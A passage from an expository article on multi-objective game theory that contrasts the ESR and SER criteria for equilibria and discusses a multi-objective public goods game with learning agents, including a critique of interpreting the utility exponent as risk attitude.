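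Under ESR, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 chooses L or R with equal probability and player 2 chooses M. Every round ends in (3, 1) or (1, 3), which is worth 10 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Neither player gains by switching, since player 1 would get 8 from M and player 2 would average 2 from L or R. Under SER, these strategies are not an equilibrium, because their average payoff of (2, 2) is worth 8 to player 1, who could get 10 by always choosing L.

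Player 1's convex utility function prevents an equilibrium under scalarised expected returns (SER), because averaging over different outcomes lowers player 1's utility. If every player's utility function were concave, a standard theorem would guarantee an equilibrium under SER.

The 2021 paper also considers games in which some players use ESR and others use SER. In this example, the coin-toss equilibrium still holds if only player 2 switches to SER, because an average of (2, 2) is the best result that player can get. If only player 1 switches, no equilibrium exists.

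A mediator can sometimes help. Suppose a mediator tosses the coin, privately tells player 1 to choose L or R, and tells player 2 to choose M. If player 1 evaluates the average payoff after hearing the instruction, following it gives a utility of 10 and no other choice gives more, so this is a *correlated equilibrium*. But if player 1 averages over both possible instructions, the average payoff is (2, 2) again, and ignoring the mediator is better. Rădulescu and colleagues prove more generally that a correlated equilibrium can exist without a Nash equilibrium when players evaluate each instruction separately. They also prove that neither has to exist when players average over all instructions.

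### Sharing a public good

In a public goods game, each player either keeps some coins or puts them in a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor $f$ and divides it equally. With two players, four coins each and $f = 1.5$, a player who contributes all four gets only three back from that contribution. Each player therefore does better by keeping the coins, although each would end up with six if both contributed everything and four if neither contributed.

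Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, treat the share of the pot, $g^C$, and the coins kept, $g^I$, as two objectives. They apply this utility function to the average returns, so the criterion is SER:

$$u = (g^C)^{\beta} + g^I$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the ordinary game. With $\beta = 2$, contributing is better whatever the other player does. It is worth 9 instead of 4 if the other player keeps their coins, and 36 instead of 13 if the other player contributes. With $\beta = 0.5$, always keeping the coins beats always contributing in both cases.

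In the experiments, groups of four agents drawn from a pool of 20 played ten rounds at a time, with $f$ between 0.5 and 6.5. With $\beta = 1$, agents contributed when $f$ was above 4, where contributing pays for itself, and kept their coins when $f$ was below 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, they mostly kept their coins at every value of $f$. With $\beta$ at 2 or more, contributions rose sharply. When agents saw only a noisy estimate of $f$, they contributed more in the games where contributing doesn't pay for itself.

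In mixed groups, however, where each agent had its own $\beta$ drawn from a distribution centered around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, cooperation broke down even at $f = 6.5$. Cooperation increased when $\beta$ varied more widely between agents.

Orzan and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as an attitude to risk and conclude that risk-seeking agents cooperate more. The evidence for this interpretation is weak, because under SER a gamble and a certain payoff with the same average have the same utility. The exponent also changes the exchange rate between the objectives in a way that depends on the units. If the players in the two-player example count their money in tens of coins, four coins become 0.4. With $\beta = 2$ and a partner who contributes, contributing is worth 0.36 and keeping the money 0.49. Keeping it is also better if the partner keeps theirs, so the change of units reverses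 the prediction.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) covers games with many steps. It proves that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium if the players apply their utility functions at each step. Under SER, an equilibrium may not exist even in a one-step game where each player's utility is strictly increasing. This strengthens the earlier result, because player 2's utility in that example, a product, isn't strictly increasing. It gives both (4, 0) and (3, 0) a value of zero.

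An equilibrium under the per-step criterion can still be dominated on average returns, just as the courier's coin toss dominates C.
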